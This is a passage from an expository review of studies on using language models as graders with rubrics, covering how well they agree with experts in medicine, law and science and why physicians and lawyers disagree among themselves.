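*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated essay scoring (AES), covers a larger set of criteria. It uses 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, which two to five people had scored on a total of 103 criteria. The researchers tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, then replaced one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stayed the same or rose on 91 of the 103 criteria. On 90, models also passed a test of whether they could replace a human annotator.

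If LLM graders generally did poorly on specialised subject matter, there would have been far more than 12 failures. But the result probably overstates the agreement a teacher could expect. With so many configurations, some will match the human scores partly by luck, and a teacher would have to choose one before seeing those scores. Alpha is also easy to maintain on a criterion where the human raters already disagree.

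Earlier studies reviewed by Baumartz and colleagues have mixed findings. Emirtekin and Özarslan found higher agreement on factual criteria than on those that required inference or awareness of context. Borse and colleagues, who used LLMs to analyse transcripts, reported more difficulty with themes not specific to the field.

### Agreeing on a criterion and agreeing on a ranking

Benchmarks mainly exist to compare systems, and a grader can rank systems well despite many wrong verdicts. In *LEXRUBRIC*, Qwen3.6-27B and a legal expert disagreed on a fifth of the criteria but put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order, on average. The six models form only 15 pairs, so one or two pairs were ordered differently.

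Rankings can survive because errors partly cancel out. Suppose a system truly meets a share $p$ of the criteria, and the grader gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, whatever the system. The expected share of passes is then

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

If $e$ is 0.2, a system that should score 60% scores 56%, and one that should score 70% scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the order stays the same, and a test with enough criteria will usually rank the two systems correctly.

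A grader can rank two systems wrongly if its errors favour one of them. In the research-plan study, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained model's medical plans only 28.5% of the time, while GPT-5-Thinking preferred them 60.7% of the time. The two graders favoured different models, and grading more plans wouldn't resolve the disagreement. No medical experts compared these plans, so it is unclear which grader was closer to expert opinion.

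A ranking can also look unreliable when individual scores are close. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM graders (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with three people trained in psychiatry. The models and experts scored replies to 1,000 messages from counselling datasets from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which produced the dataset MentalAlign-70k.

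Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores for each system that had written replies, then compared each grader's averages with the experts' using a form of ICC that ignores a constant difference between their scores. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest of the four graders. "Inflation" is how far a grader's average score exceeded the experts'. "Expert spread" is the gap between the highest and lowest average scores the experts gave a system. The squared errors are too large to come from system averages, so they must describe individual ratings.

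| Attribute | ICC for systems | Inflation | Expert spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to 0.46 | 1.44 | 0.83 to 1.03 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 to 1.39 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.75 | 1.52 | 0.91 to 1.35 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.76 to 1.08 |
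| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.05 to 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The LLM graders usually gave higher scores than the experts, especially for empathy. But they ranked the systems on empathy much as the experts did, so subtracting a constant from their empathy scores would correct a good part of the error.

Safety, by contrast, has the lowest consistency for systems in the table but the smallest errors on individual ratings. The experts' average safety scores for the nine systems ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, and the top three were within 0.01 of one another, so even a careful grader would struggle to reproduce that order. The small errors are weak evidence that a grader can spot unsafe replies, because almost every reply got a high score and few were unsafe.

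Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety and relevance may require domain expertise that the models lack. That is plausible for safety, but relevance mostly means staying on topic, which a lay reader can judge. Giving useful guidance to someone in distress surely takes more training, yet the graders were very good at ranking systems on guidance. The narrow spread of the experts' scores doesn't fully explain the weaker agreement either. Their scores for understanding were bunched about as closely as those for relevance, yet three of the four graders reached an ICC of at least 0.79 on understanding. Many of these estimates are very uncertain because the study covered only nine systems. For example, Gemini's ICC for safety has a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.87.

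### Which expert criteria show the fall

Agreement falls most clearly when the grader has to judge whether something is good enough. Examples include how much credit a partly correct derivation deserves, whether a research plan justifies its choices, and whether an explanation would suit a particular client. These judgments usually require knowledge of the field, but they also require a threshold, and the physics instructors themselves disagreed about the threshold.

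Agreement falls much less when the criterion specifies the fact, figure or step to look for, even if only a specialist could have supplied it. It also falls little for textbook concepts with a settled correct use, such as constant acceleration. The legal criteria are between these groups because many specify a rule, but a grader still has to decide whether a loose or incomplete statement of it counts.

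There is therefore no typical level of agreement for medicine, law or science. A radiology criterion that gives the correct measurement may be easier to grade than one about whether a dietitian's advice is clear. For safety in mental health, the evidence is too weak to show whether criteria are easier or harder to grade.

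## Do graders lack the knowledge, or do criteria leave the standard unstated?

A grader judging whether something is good enough can lack either the necessary knowledge or a clear threshold. For example, full marks on the "Key literature" criterion in *Exposía* require most of the cited works to be highly relevant. A grader without knowledge of the research on tumour tissue can't tell which citations are highly relevant, but even with that knowledge, it could disagree with an instructor about whether a general survey article counts as highly relevant in a bachelor's proposal.

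The two explanations predict different errors and different fixes. If the grader lacks knowledge, its errors should cluster on questions it couldn't answer itself, and a stronger model or a correct reference answer should remove many of them. If the criteria leave the standard unstated, strong models should make errors too, perhaps all in the same direction. Agreement should rise when an expert writes down what meets the criterion, even if the added text contains no new facts.

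Most experiments give the grader domain knowledge and clarify the standard at the same time. For example, a model answer written by a financial professional supplies the right figure and also shows how complete an answer should be. Interpreting each study's results therefore requires knowing exactly what it added to the grader's prompt.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 difficult questions about business and finance, with full answers. The professionals then judged whether 1,200 answers from various models were correct, some to the new questions and some to hard questions from MT-Bench, a general chatbot benchmark. LLM graders without a reference answer agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the graders an expert-written reference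 largely solved the problem.

This is the most direct evidence that graders lack knowledge. The graders always had to decide whether an answer was correct, so an unstated standard should also have hurt agreement on the questions they could answer. Many of these questions also leave fairly little room for opinion. For example, the dataset for *No Free Labels* includes questions on how to calculate the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio and how a provision differs from a contingent liability.

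The comparison doesn't isolate knowledge completely. Whether a grader counts as able to answer a question depends on an expert's idea of a correct answer. Suppose the experts wanted a full calculation and a grader accepted a rough estimate. The grader would be marked wrong on the question and then pass other models' rough estimates, even though it could do the full calculation. An expert-written reference would fix this as well, by showing what the experts expected. A reference with only the final figure would isolate knowledge better.

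The evidence from specialised text is weaker. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, score four kinds of text against human-written criteria. The models' scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 to 0.9 for chatbot dialogue and assistant replies, about 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

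A good part of the fall had already happened with news articles, which take no specialised knowledge to follow, so missing knowledge may not fully explain the low figure for biomedical papers. Judging a summary means comparing it with a much longer text, which may be hard whatever the subject.

The same models also wrote and applied their own criteria. Siro and colleagues measured reliability by correlating each model's scores with and without examples in the prompt, so this test involves no human scores. Averaged over the five models, the correlation was 0.56 for biomedical summaries, 0.68 for dialogue, 0.78 for assistant replies and 0.81 for news summaries. However, GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.25 pulls down the biomedical average, and Llama and Mixtral were more consistent on biomedical summaries than on dialogue.

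Siro and colleagues also suggest that models need specialised knowledge to come up with the criteria people use for biomedical summaries, but their published figures don't support this. When the models wrote criteria without seeing examples, on average 73% of their criteria for biomedical summaries matched a human criterion, compared with 61% for news summaries.

### Criteria written by people and by models

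If graders struggle because the standard is unstated, they should do much better with criteria written by people than with criteria they write themselves. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about everyday matters, code, science and safety. They favoured pairs in which the worse response looked better, for example because it was longer or sounded more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. The table shows how often each grader picked the response that people preferred.

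| Grader | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Even the best graders did little better than chance without human criteria. Using human criteria instead of their own improved their performance by 22 to 28 points.

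A lack of ability can't explain most of the gap. DeepSeek-v3.2 ranked last of the seven models without criteria and second with human criteria, so it must have been able to do most of the checking. Stronger models didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Pro gained only three points from writing its own criteria, and with human criteria it did slightly worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

In one published case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required a response to ask for the missing rate. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so the grader preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3% and rejected the one that asked. The two sets of criteria differed on whether a good answer should guess the rate, not on how compound interest works.

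The gap was especially wide for safety, where the right answer often depends on a policy about when to refuse. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 31% of the safety pairs right with its own criteria and 95% with the human ones, although there were only about 80 such pairs. Its accuracy on science and mathematics rose from 56% to 89%, but that gain is harder to interpret because the human criteria may also have supplied facts, such as the correct result.

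Graders couldn't make up the difference by writing more criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating criteria, which recovered 26% to 54% of the human ones. The best method started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many sets of criteria it generated, but reached 75% with two human criteria per request.

*RubricBench* provides strong evidence that models fail to infer people's standards, even on requests that require little expertise. It doesn't show that unstated standards cause the further drop on expert-level criteria, because it doesn't compare criteria by the expertise they require.

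### Guidance from specialists

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question more directly, using AI-written research reports on expert-level topics. Two specialists rated the overall quality of each of 45 reports, three for each of 15 tasks. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1, graded the same reports under increasingly detailed instructions. In the table, agreement with specialists is how often a model ranked two reports on the same task in the same order as the specialists' average ratings did. Agreement among models is Krippendorff's alpha for the five graders.

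| Instructions | Agreement with specialists | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge overall quality | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Add broad dimensions of quality | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Add 101 detailed criteria | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Add a specialist's guidance for the task | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Naming the dimensions of quality improved agreement, but dividing them into 101 criteria did not. The specialist's guidance then raised agreement from 0.76 to 0.84. With three reports per task, there are only 45 pairs in total, so this gain means the average grader ordered three or four more pairs correctly.

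The guidance mixes facts with standards. One published example has twelve statements about a report on value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best course of action by repeatedly improving an estimate of how good each situation is. Some supply mathematical facts, such as that the sign of the rewards doesn't affect convergence as long as rewards are bounded and the algorithm discounts future ones. Others set requirements that a mathematician couldn't deduce from the topic, such as including examples detailed enough to reproduce. The grading prompt also ruled out high scores for reports that didn't meet the guidance.

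The gain in agreement from 0.76 to 0.84 could come from either the facts in the guidance or the requirements it states. A second test by Han and colleagues makes it less likely that the graders mainly lacked facts. When graders had the guidance without the 101 criteria, agreement was 0.76, the same as with the criteria and no guidance. If they had mainly lacked facts, the guidance alone should have produced most of the gain, but the gain appeared only when they had both. However, a difference of a few pairs is weak evidence, and a better test would give some graders only the facts from the guidance and others only the requirements.

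With the full instructions, GPT-5-mini reached 0.87, nearly as high as GPT-5.2 at 0.89 and above Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.82. Evidently, a cheap model can do well when a specialist supplies both the facts and the standard. This result is consistent with graders lacking the knowledge and with criteria leaving the standard unstated, but it suggests that paying for specialists' time may improve agreement more than paying for a larger grader.

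### Graders that have both the facts and the standard

Some errors fit neither explanation, because the grader has all the information it needs and still gets the verdict wrong.

Drilling crews on oil and gas wells write short daily reports in a heavily abbreviated style. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had models generate sentences for these reports from sensor data, and had LLM graders compare each sentence with a reference. With the simplest prompt, the graders gave a single score. A second prompt listed eight weighted criteria, with half the weight on whether the sentence named the right operation. In a third version, the grader scored the criteria and an external program combined the scores.

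The reference sentence supplied the facts, but the weights are purely a matter of standards. Nobody could infer from knowledge of drilling that the main operation should count for exactly half the score. Larger graders agreed substantially better with human experts when given instructions distilled from expert annotators, which supports the idea that the standard had been missing. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* notes in its abstract that changes to the prompt and to the way scores were combined still shifted reliability considerably, even for larger graders.

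Even with the detailed criteria, smaller graders failed to track numbers and terminology, and the structured prompts made their errors worse. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters tracked numbers and terminology well. Benzine and colleagues attribute the smaller graders' failures to a lack of reasoning capacity. Small models may also know less drilling jargon, and the study can't separate the two explanations because larger models usually know more and follow instructions better.

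*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), offers a way to distinguish these two explanations. Five models graded 48 answers to specialist biology questions, using rubrics of 1 to 22 items that biologists had written. The models either applied the whole rubric at once or checked one item at a time. The table shows how far a model's score was, on average, from the mean score of three biologists, as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

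| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

When the models graded with the whole rubric at once, the worst model's error was more than twice the best model's. Checking one item at a time nearly eliminated the difference. Splitting the rubric doesn't give a model any more knowledge of biology, so the weaker models probably had trouble keeping track of many requirements at once. With only 48 answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is the only one large enough to distinguish from noise, and all five models are now old.

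Dev and colleagues also had three people with no more than introductory college biology apply the same rubric. The three graders' average error was 0.187, between those of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experts who wrote the rubric items had presumably put most of the relevant knowledge into them, as with the paracetamol rule.

Strong models also misapply criteria sometimes. In *RubricBench*, the best graders reached only about 85% even with human criteria. Some of the remaining errors reflect ambiguity in people's preferences, but in others the grader correctly identified that a response failed an essential criterion and chose it anyway. For example, one criterion required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader's reasoning included the fact that a response lacked one, but the grader still preferred that response for its better explanation.

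Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found an even clearer example while checking their graders on invented medical conversations. Under one criterion, a response passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a response consisting entirely of such questions, correctly explained that it should fail, and then marked the criterion "met". GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The negative wording probably caused both errors. More medical knowledge wouldn't have helped, and the criterion stated the standard in two explicit steps.

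### Changing the wording

If the standard is unstated, rewording a criterion should help, but only if the new wording contains information about how people apply it. School essays are a useful test because judging them takes little specialised knowledge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 used and compared the models' scores with existing human ones. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the essays identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

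GPT-4o scored essays from one argumentative writing task on five qualities, such as organisation and word choice. Its average tau was 0.44 when one prompt contained all five criteria and 0.45 when each criterion had its own prompt. Adding context and three scored examples raised it to 0.53–0.54. Most of the gain came from the context and examples, but the study added them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

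Examples presumably help by showing where human raters drew the line between one score and the next. When GPT-4o gave a single overall score for the same task, its tau was 0.44 with the original set of at least ten examples and 0.39 with only three. Llama benefited much less. Its average across the five qualities was 0.52 both with all the criteria in one prompt and with the added context and examples. It started well ahead of GPT-4o, so it may have had less to gain from them.

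More detailed criteria don't always improve agreement. Huynh and colleagues found that complex criteria tended to reduce it. A strict method of combining scores, which ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every quality and better on at least one, also tended to reduce agreement.

Dev and colleagues had models do the rewriting. In one method, a model expanded the rubric with an expert persona, more explicit scoring rules and worked examples. In another, the program DSPy searched for a prompt that minimised errors on practice answers. Models wrote and scored most of that practice material, and a human expert then checked it for mistakes.

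Neither method reliably beat the original rubric. On the biology questions, the expanded rubric slightly increased the error for four of the five models. On TwistDNA, in which AI agents try to order DNA through a supplier's software, the expanded rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.04 to 0.13 but made little difference to GPT-4.1 mini. With DSPy's prompt, four models had the same error on that test, 0.188, which suggests the prompt pushed them all toward the same scores regardless of what the agents had done.

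Dev and colleagues conclude that a single, simple rubric is the best default. For the two biology tests, that was the exact rubric the biologists had used. The model that rewrote it was given the rubric and some sample questions, but no record of how the biologists scored real answers, so it could make the text longer and more orderly without bringing it closer to their standard. Nobody tested a longer version written by the biologists, so the result doesn't show that rubrics should always be short.

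### When graders agree on the wrong reading

Disagreement among graders seems to offer a cheap way to find unclear criteria. If five models interpret a phrase differently, someone can rewrite it until their interpretations match, without paying experts. Han and Kim (not the Han and Kim who wrote *DEER*) tested this with current models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

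They first split each rubric into smaller requirements and had all five models apply them to practice texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the requirements on which the models disagreed most, using the models' explanations and, where possible, examples that all five had passed or all five had failed. As a control, it rewrote the same number of randomly chosen other requirements in the same way. The models then graded new texts with each version. The rewriting did not use human scores.

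One test set was SummEval, a collection of news summaries that three experts had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The table shows how much the targeted rewriting changed agreement on SummEval, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the models, against the original rubric | +0.069 | 0.046 to 0.092 |
| Alpha among the models, against the random control | +0.074 | 0.047 to 0.097 |
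| Tau with the experts, against the original rubric | −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.021 |

The targeted rewriting made the models more consistent. The random control had almost no effect on consistency, so the choice of requirements mattered, not just the addition of examples. But the rewriting brought the models no closer to the experts. The interval for tau includes small losses and small gains, but no gain much larger than 0.02. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher for the random control than for the targeted version, though that difference could be chance.

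Suppose the word "relevant" has two plausible readings, and two of the five models read it as the experts do while three read it the other way. Four of the ten possible pairs of models then share a reading, and 40% of the models match the experts. If the new wording adopts either reading, all ten pairs agree, but every model matches the experts if it adopts their reading and none does if it adopts the majority's. We therefore can't tell from the models' agreement alone which reading the new wording adopted.

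An editor that adopted each reading as often as the models held it would choose the experts' reading 40% of the time. Agreement among the models would then rise from 40% to 100%, but the share of models matching the experts would stay at 40% on average. The SummEval results look much like this, although Han and Kim didn't identify which readings the experts held.

Unstated standards limit what better models can achieve. If experts apply a standard that isn't in the criterion or anything else the models have seen, comparing the models with one another can't reveal it. A more knowledgeable model might guess the standard better because it has read more of what experts in the field have written, but the customs of one course or one panel of physicians may not appear in any text.

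The other two test sets add little evidence. On medical conversations from HealthBench, the rewriting did not detectably change agreement among the models or with physicians. It altered only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the cases, so a useful edit might have gone undetected. On a set of chatbot dialogues, agreement among the models rose by 0.027, less than the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance, and agreement with people barely changed. A Claude model wrote the edits and three of the graders were Claude models, so the new wording may have suited those graders in particular.

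The results from *DEER* suggest the same. When graders scored named dimensions instead of overall quality, they agreed less with one another but more with the specialists. When they received a specialist's guidance, both kinds of agreement rose. Unlike the SummEval rewriting, this guidance supplied facts as well as standards, but it also came from someone who knew what specialists wanted.

Models' disagreement can still be useful. Han and Kim describe an earlier method, CalibratedRubric, which discards criteria on which models disagree instead of rewriting them. This did raise agreement with human labels, but the discarded criteria may be the ones that require the most expertise, in which case agreement improves because the test has become easier. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous requirements, then using a small number of human scores or the original instructions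 to decide what those requirements should mean.

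## Why do experts disagree with one another?

Human scores can settle what a requirement means only if the scorers agree, and physicians often don't. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why, using the physician verdicts from HealthBench's test of GPT-4.1 as a grader. Each case pairs an AI answer to a health question with one criterion, which physicians mark "met" or "not met". The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, but only 34 criteria, which cover matters such as asking for context and referring emergencies.

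Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. Physicians marked the criterion "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two raters with that pass rate would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.36.

### Where the variance lies

Borgohain and Mariathas first broke down the variance in the verdicts. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, which comes to about 0.18 here. Their model treats each verdict as a sum:

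$$\text{verdict} = \text{average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{residual}$$

The physician term measures how lenient a physician is in general, and the criterion term measures how easy a criterion is to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas call what remains the case-level residual, because it depends on the particular case rather than on the physician or the criterion.

| Source | Share of the variance in verdicts |
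|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Case-level residual | 81.8% |

The 81.8% residual includes differences between answers as well as any disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the answer. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and every physician passes the first and fails the second. The physicians agree, but the difference between the two answers still goes into the residual.

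The published figures allow a rough split of the 81.8 points into disagreement about the same case and differences between cases. If two physicians disagree on a share $d$ of cases, the variance within cases is $d/2$. Here $d$ is 0.225, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 62% of the total. Subtracting the physicians' general leniency leaves roughly 60 points of disagreement about the same case. The other 22 or so are differences between cases that physicians see alike.

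Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed what predicts whether physicians disagree on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the statistical model. Knowing the criterion therefore helps somewhat to predict whether an answer will pass, but very little to predict whether physicians will agree on it.

A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement either. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A physician could still be strict on one criterion and lenient on another, which an overall leniency score would miss. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this to their model, it accounted for about half of the variance in verdicts previously attributed to the criterion, and the residual variance didn't change.

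Medical specialty made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. An LLM sorted the questions into 26 specialties, and physicians split on 20.8% of the cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. An overall test found some variation among specialties, but no two differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons. There was also no detectable drop in disagreement when physicians graded questions in their own specialty, but this evidence is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded.

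### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest predictor of disagreement was whether the question left out something the physicians needed to know. A separate group of physicians had judged what kind of uncertainty was present in 711 of the questions. Uncertainty is "reducible" if it comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and "irreducible" if medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty (95% interval) |
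|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not answering the medical question themselves, and they may well agree that a good answer to an unsettled question admits the uncertainty.

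*ClinAlign* (2026) has its own classification of health questions, which defines uncertainty as irreducible if resolving it takes an examination, a test or an in-person visit. For example, nobody can tell from a typed description whether a mole is cancerous, but most physicians would want the answer to recommend having it examined. However, if someone asks which painkiller to take without mentioning their age or other medicines, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a patient on blood thinners. They could then grade the same answer differently even though they agree about all the pharmacology.

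The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variance in whether physicians split, but this figure can be low even when split rates differ a lot between types, because individual splits are hard to predict. If adding the missing details to the questions that lacked them lowered their split rate from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 splits in the table (31%) would disappear.

This estimate assumes that missing information causes the extra disagreement. The published comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant, so some of the difference could come from the criteria that apply to incomplete questions, such as whether the answer asks for more context. Of the seven groups of criteria in HealthBench, the one on seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%. However, a separate set of labels shows a similar pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases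 where the question lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough.

### Borderline answers

Physicians also disagree more often about answers of middling quality. This would happen if each physician passed an answer only when it met a personal standard. Small differences between those standards wouldn't change the grade of an excellent or terrible answer, but they would divide physicians on a borderline one. Two physicians chosen at random will disagree about 10% of the time on an answer that 95% of physicians would pass, and half the time on an answer that only half would pass.

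The HealthBench data roughly fit this picture. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" verdicts as a measure of quality. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases where it was below 50%. The fitted disagreement curve also falls for the worst answers, though the lowest published group is too broad to show by how much.

Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement. If only one of two physicians passes an answer, the pass rate is 50% and the case counts as a split. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case's own verdicts out of its quality score, the relationship remained, but the share of variance it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. They also cite research by Elmore and colleagues on breast biopsies, in which concordance among pathologists was 75.3% overall but 48% for atypia,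 the borderline category between harmless and cancerous tissue.

### How much follows from one dataset

In HealthBench, disagreement among physicians depended more on whether they had enough information and whether the answer was borderline than on the branch of medicine. How specialised the question is, then, isn't the main reason they disagree.

A question's medical specialty doesn't show how much expertise is needed to judge it (one about eyes isn't necessarily harder than one about a cough), and nobody has labelled the 34 criteria by how much knowledge they require. Most of them are general rules for a good answer that apply across many fields. Three LLMs classified the individual requirements in these criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and by majority vote 70% were normative, meaning that they call for a value judgment about what is appropriate. Physicians disagreed slightly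 more often on criteria with more normative wording. The 34 criteria are also a tiny part of HealthBench. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and often name a specific fact, and the analysis can't show whether experts would disagree more or less on those.

Physicians can agree much more when they judge correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. The questions and answers differ from HealthBench's in too many ways to attribute all of the higher agreement to the kind of judgment, but physicians can clearly mostly agree on questions that require medical training.

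### Does the scoring format create disagreement?

Experts may also look more divided than they are because of how researchers ask them to record their judgments. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two formats on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a client interview. For each task, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in respects such as precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, scored responses against an expert-written rubric on some tasks and chose the better of two responses on others.

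Yang and colleagues measured how well pairwise comparisons and rubric scores recovered the intended order of quality. For each task, they pooled the lawyers' judgments, ranked the three quality levels and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare a pair and 4.7 minutes to score a single response.

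The gap is much smaller for single judgments. A lawyer comparing two responses preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put the pair in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling magnifies this difference. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 judgments per task. If each judgment is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. So the correlation of 0.908 mainly shows how well lawyers judge as a group.

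Length also accounts for much of the advantage, because the better responses were usually longer. In a follow-up with 300 matched comparisons, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker response to reverse the length order. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length, and that their success rate would be about 57% if length were balanced. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions, but lawyers in a hurry may also have favoured the longer text because of its length alone.

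In *JudgmentBench*, two lawyers could agree on every criterion and still fail to recover the intended order, because the rubrics often missed the difference in quality. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. When lawyers chose between two quality levels, their choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Rubric scores had a reliability of 0.442 on the 206 occasions when several lawyers scored the same response. These two figures are on different scales, and the lawyers comparing pairs generally saw different versions of the responses. *JudgmentBench* therefore shows that the format affects what expert scores measure, but it doesn't show how much disagreement the format causes.

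A yes-or-no format can itself create disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to choose one. Two such raters have the same opinion but will sometimes give opposite verdicts. Adding a "maybe" option, or letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable, would show that they agree.

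This happens in practice, at least outside specialist fields. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. At first they had chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers they accepted as equally right as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Some of the HealthBench splits on borderline answers may be of this kind, but there is no way to tell how many because the physicians could only mark a criterion "met" or "not met".

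### Four sources of disagreement

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that the right remedy for a bad label depends on its cause. They identify five causes from 132 publications and ten interviews: error, ambiguous instructions, items with too little information, subjectivity, and raters from the wrong population. The table adapts their scheme to grading by qualified experts, where an instruction is usually ambiguous because it leaves a threshold unstated.

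| Source | What happens | Can it be removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An expert overlooks something or misapplies the criterion | Largely, by checking and regrading |
| Different thresholds | Experts notice the same things but draw the line in different places | Often, by stating where the line is |
| Missing information | Experts fill a gap in the case with different assumptions | Often, by supplying the details or the assumption |
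| Defensible difference of view | Experts weigh the same facts differently | Only by choosing one view over another |

The *Exposía* instructor was simply wrong about whether drafts included a name, date and student number. Errors are harder to recognise when the criterion requires judgment, because a careless verdict and a considered minority opinion look the same in the data. Harvey and colleagues recommend having the same person grade some items twice. An expert who reverses a verdict without new information was probably unsure or inattentive the first time, while one who repeats it is more likely to disagree with their colleagues.

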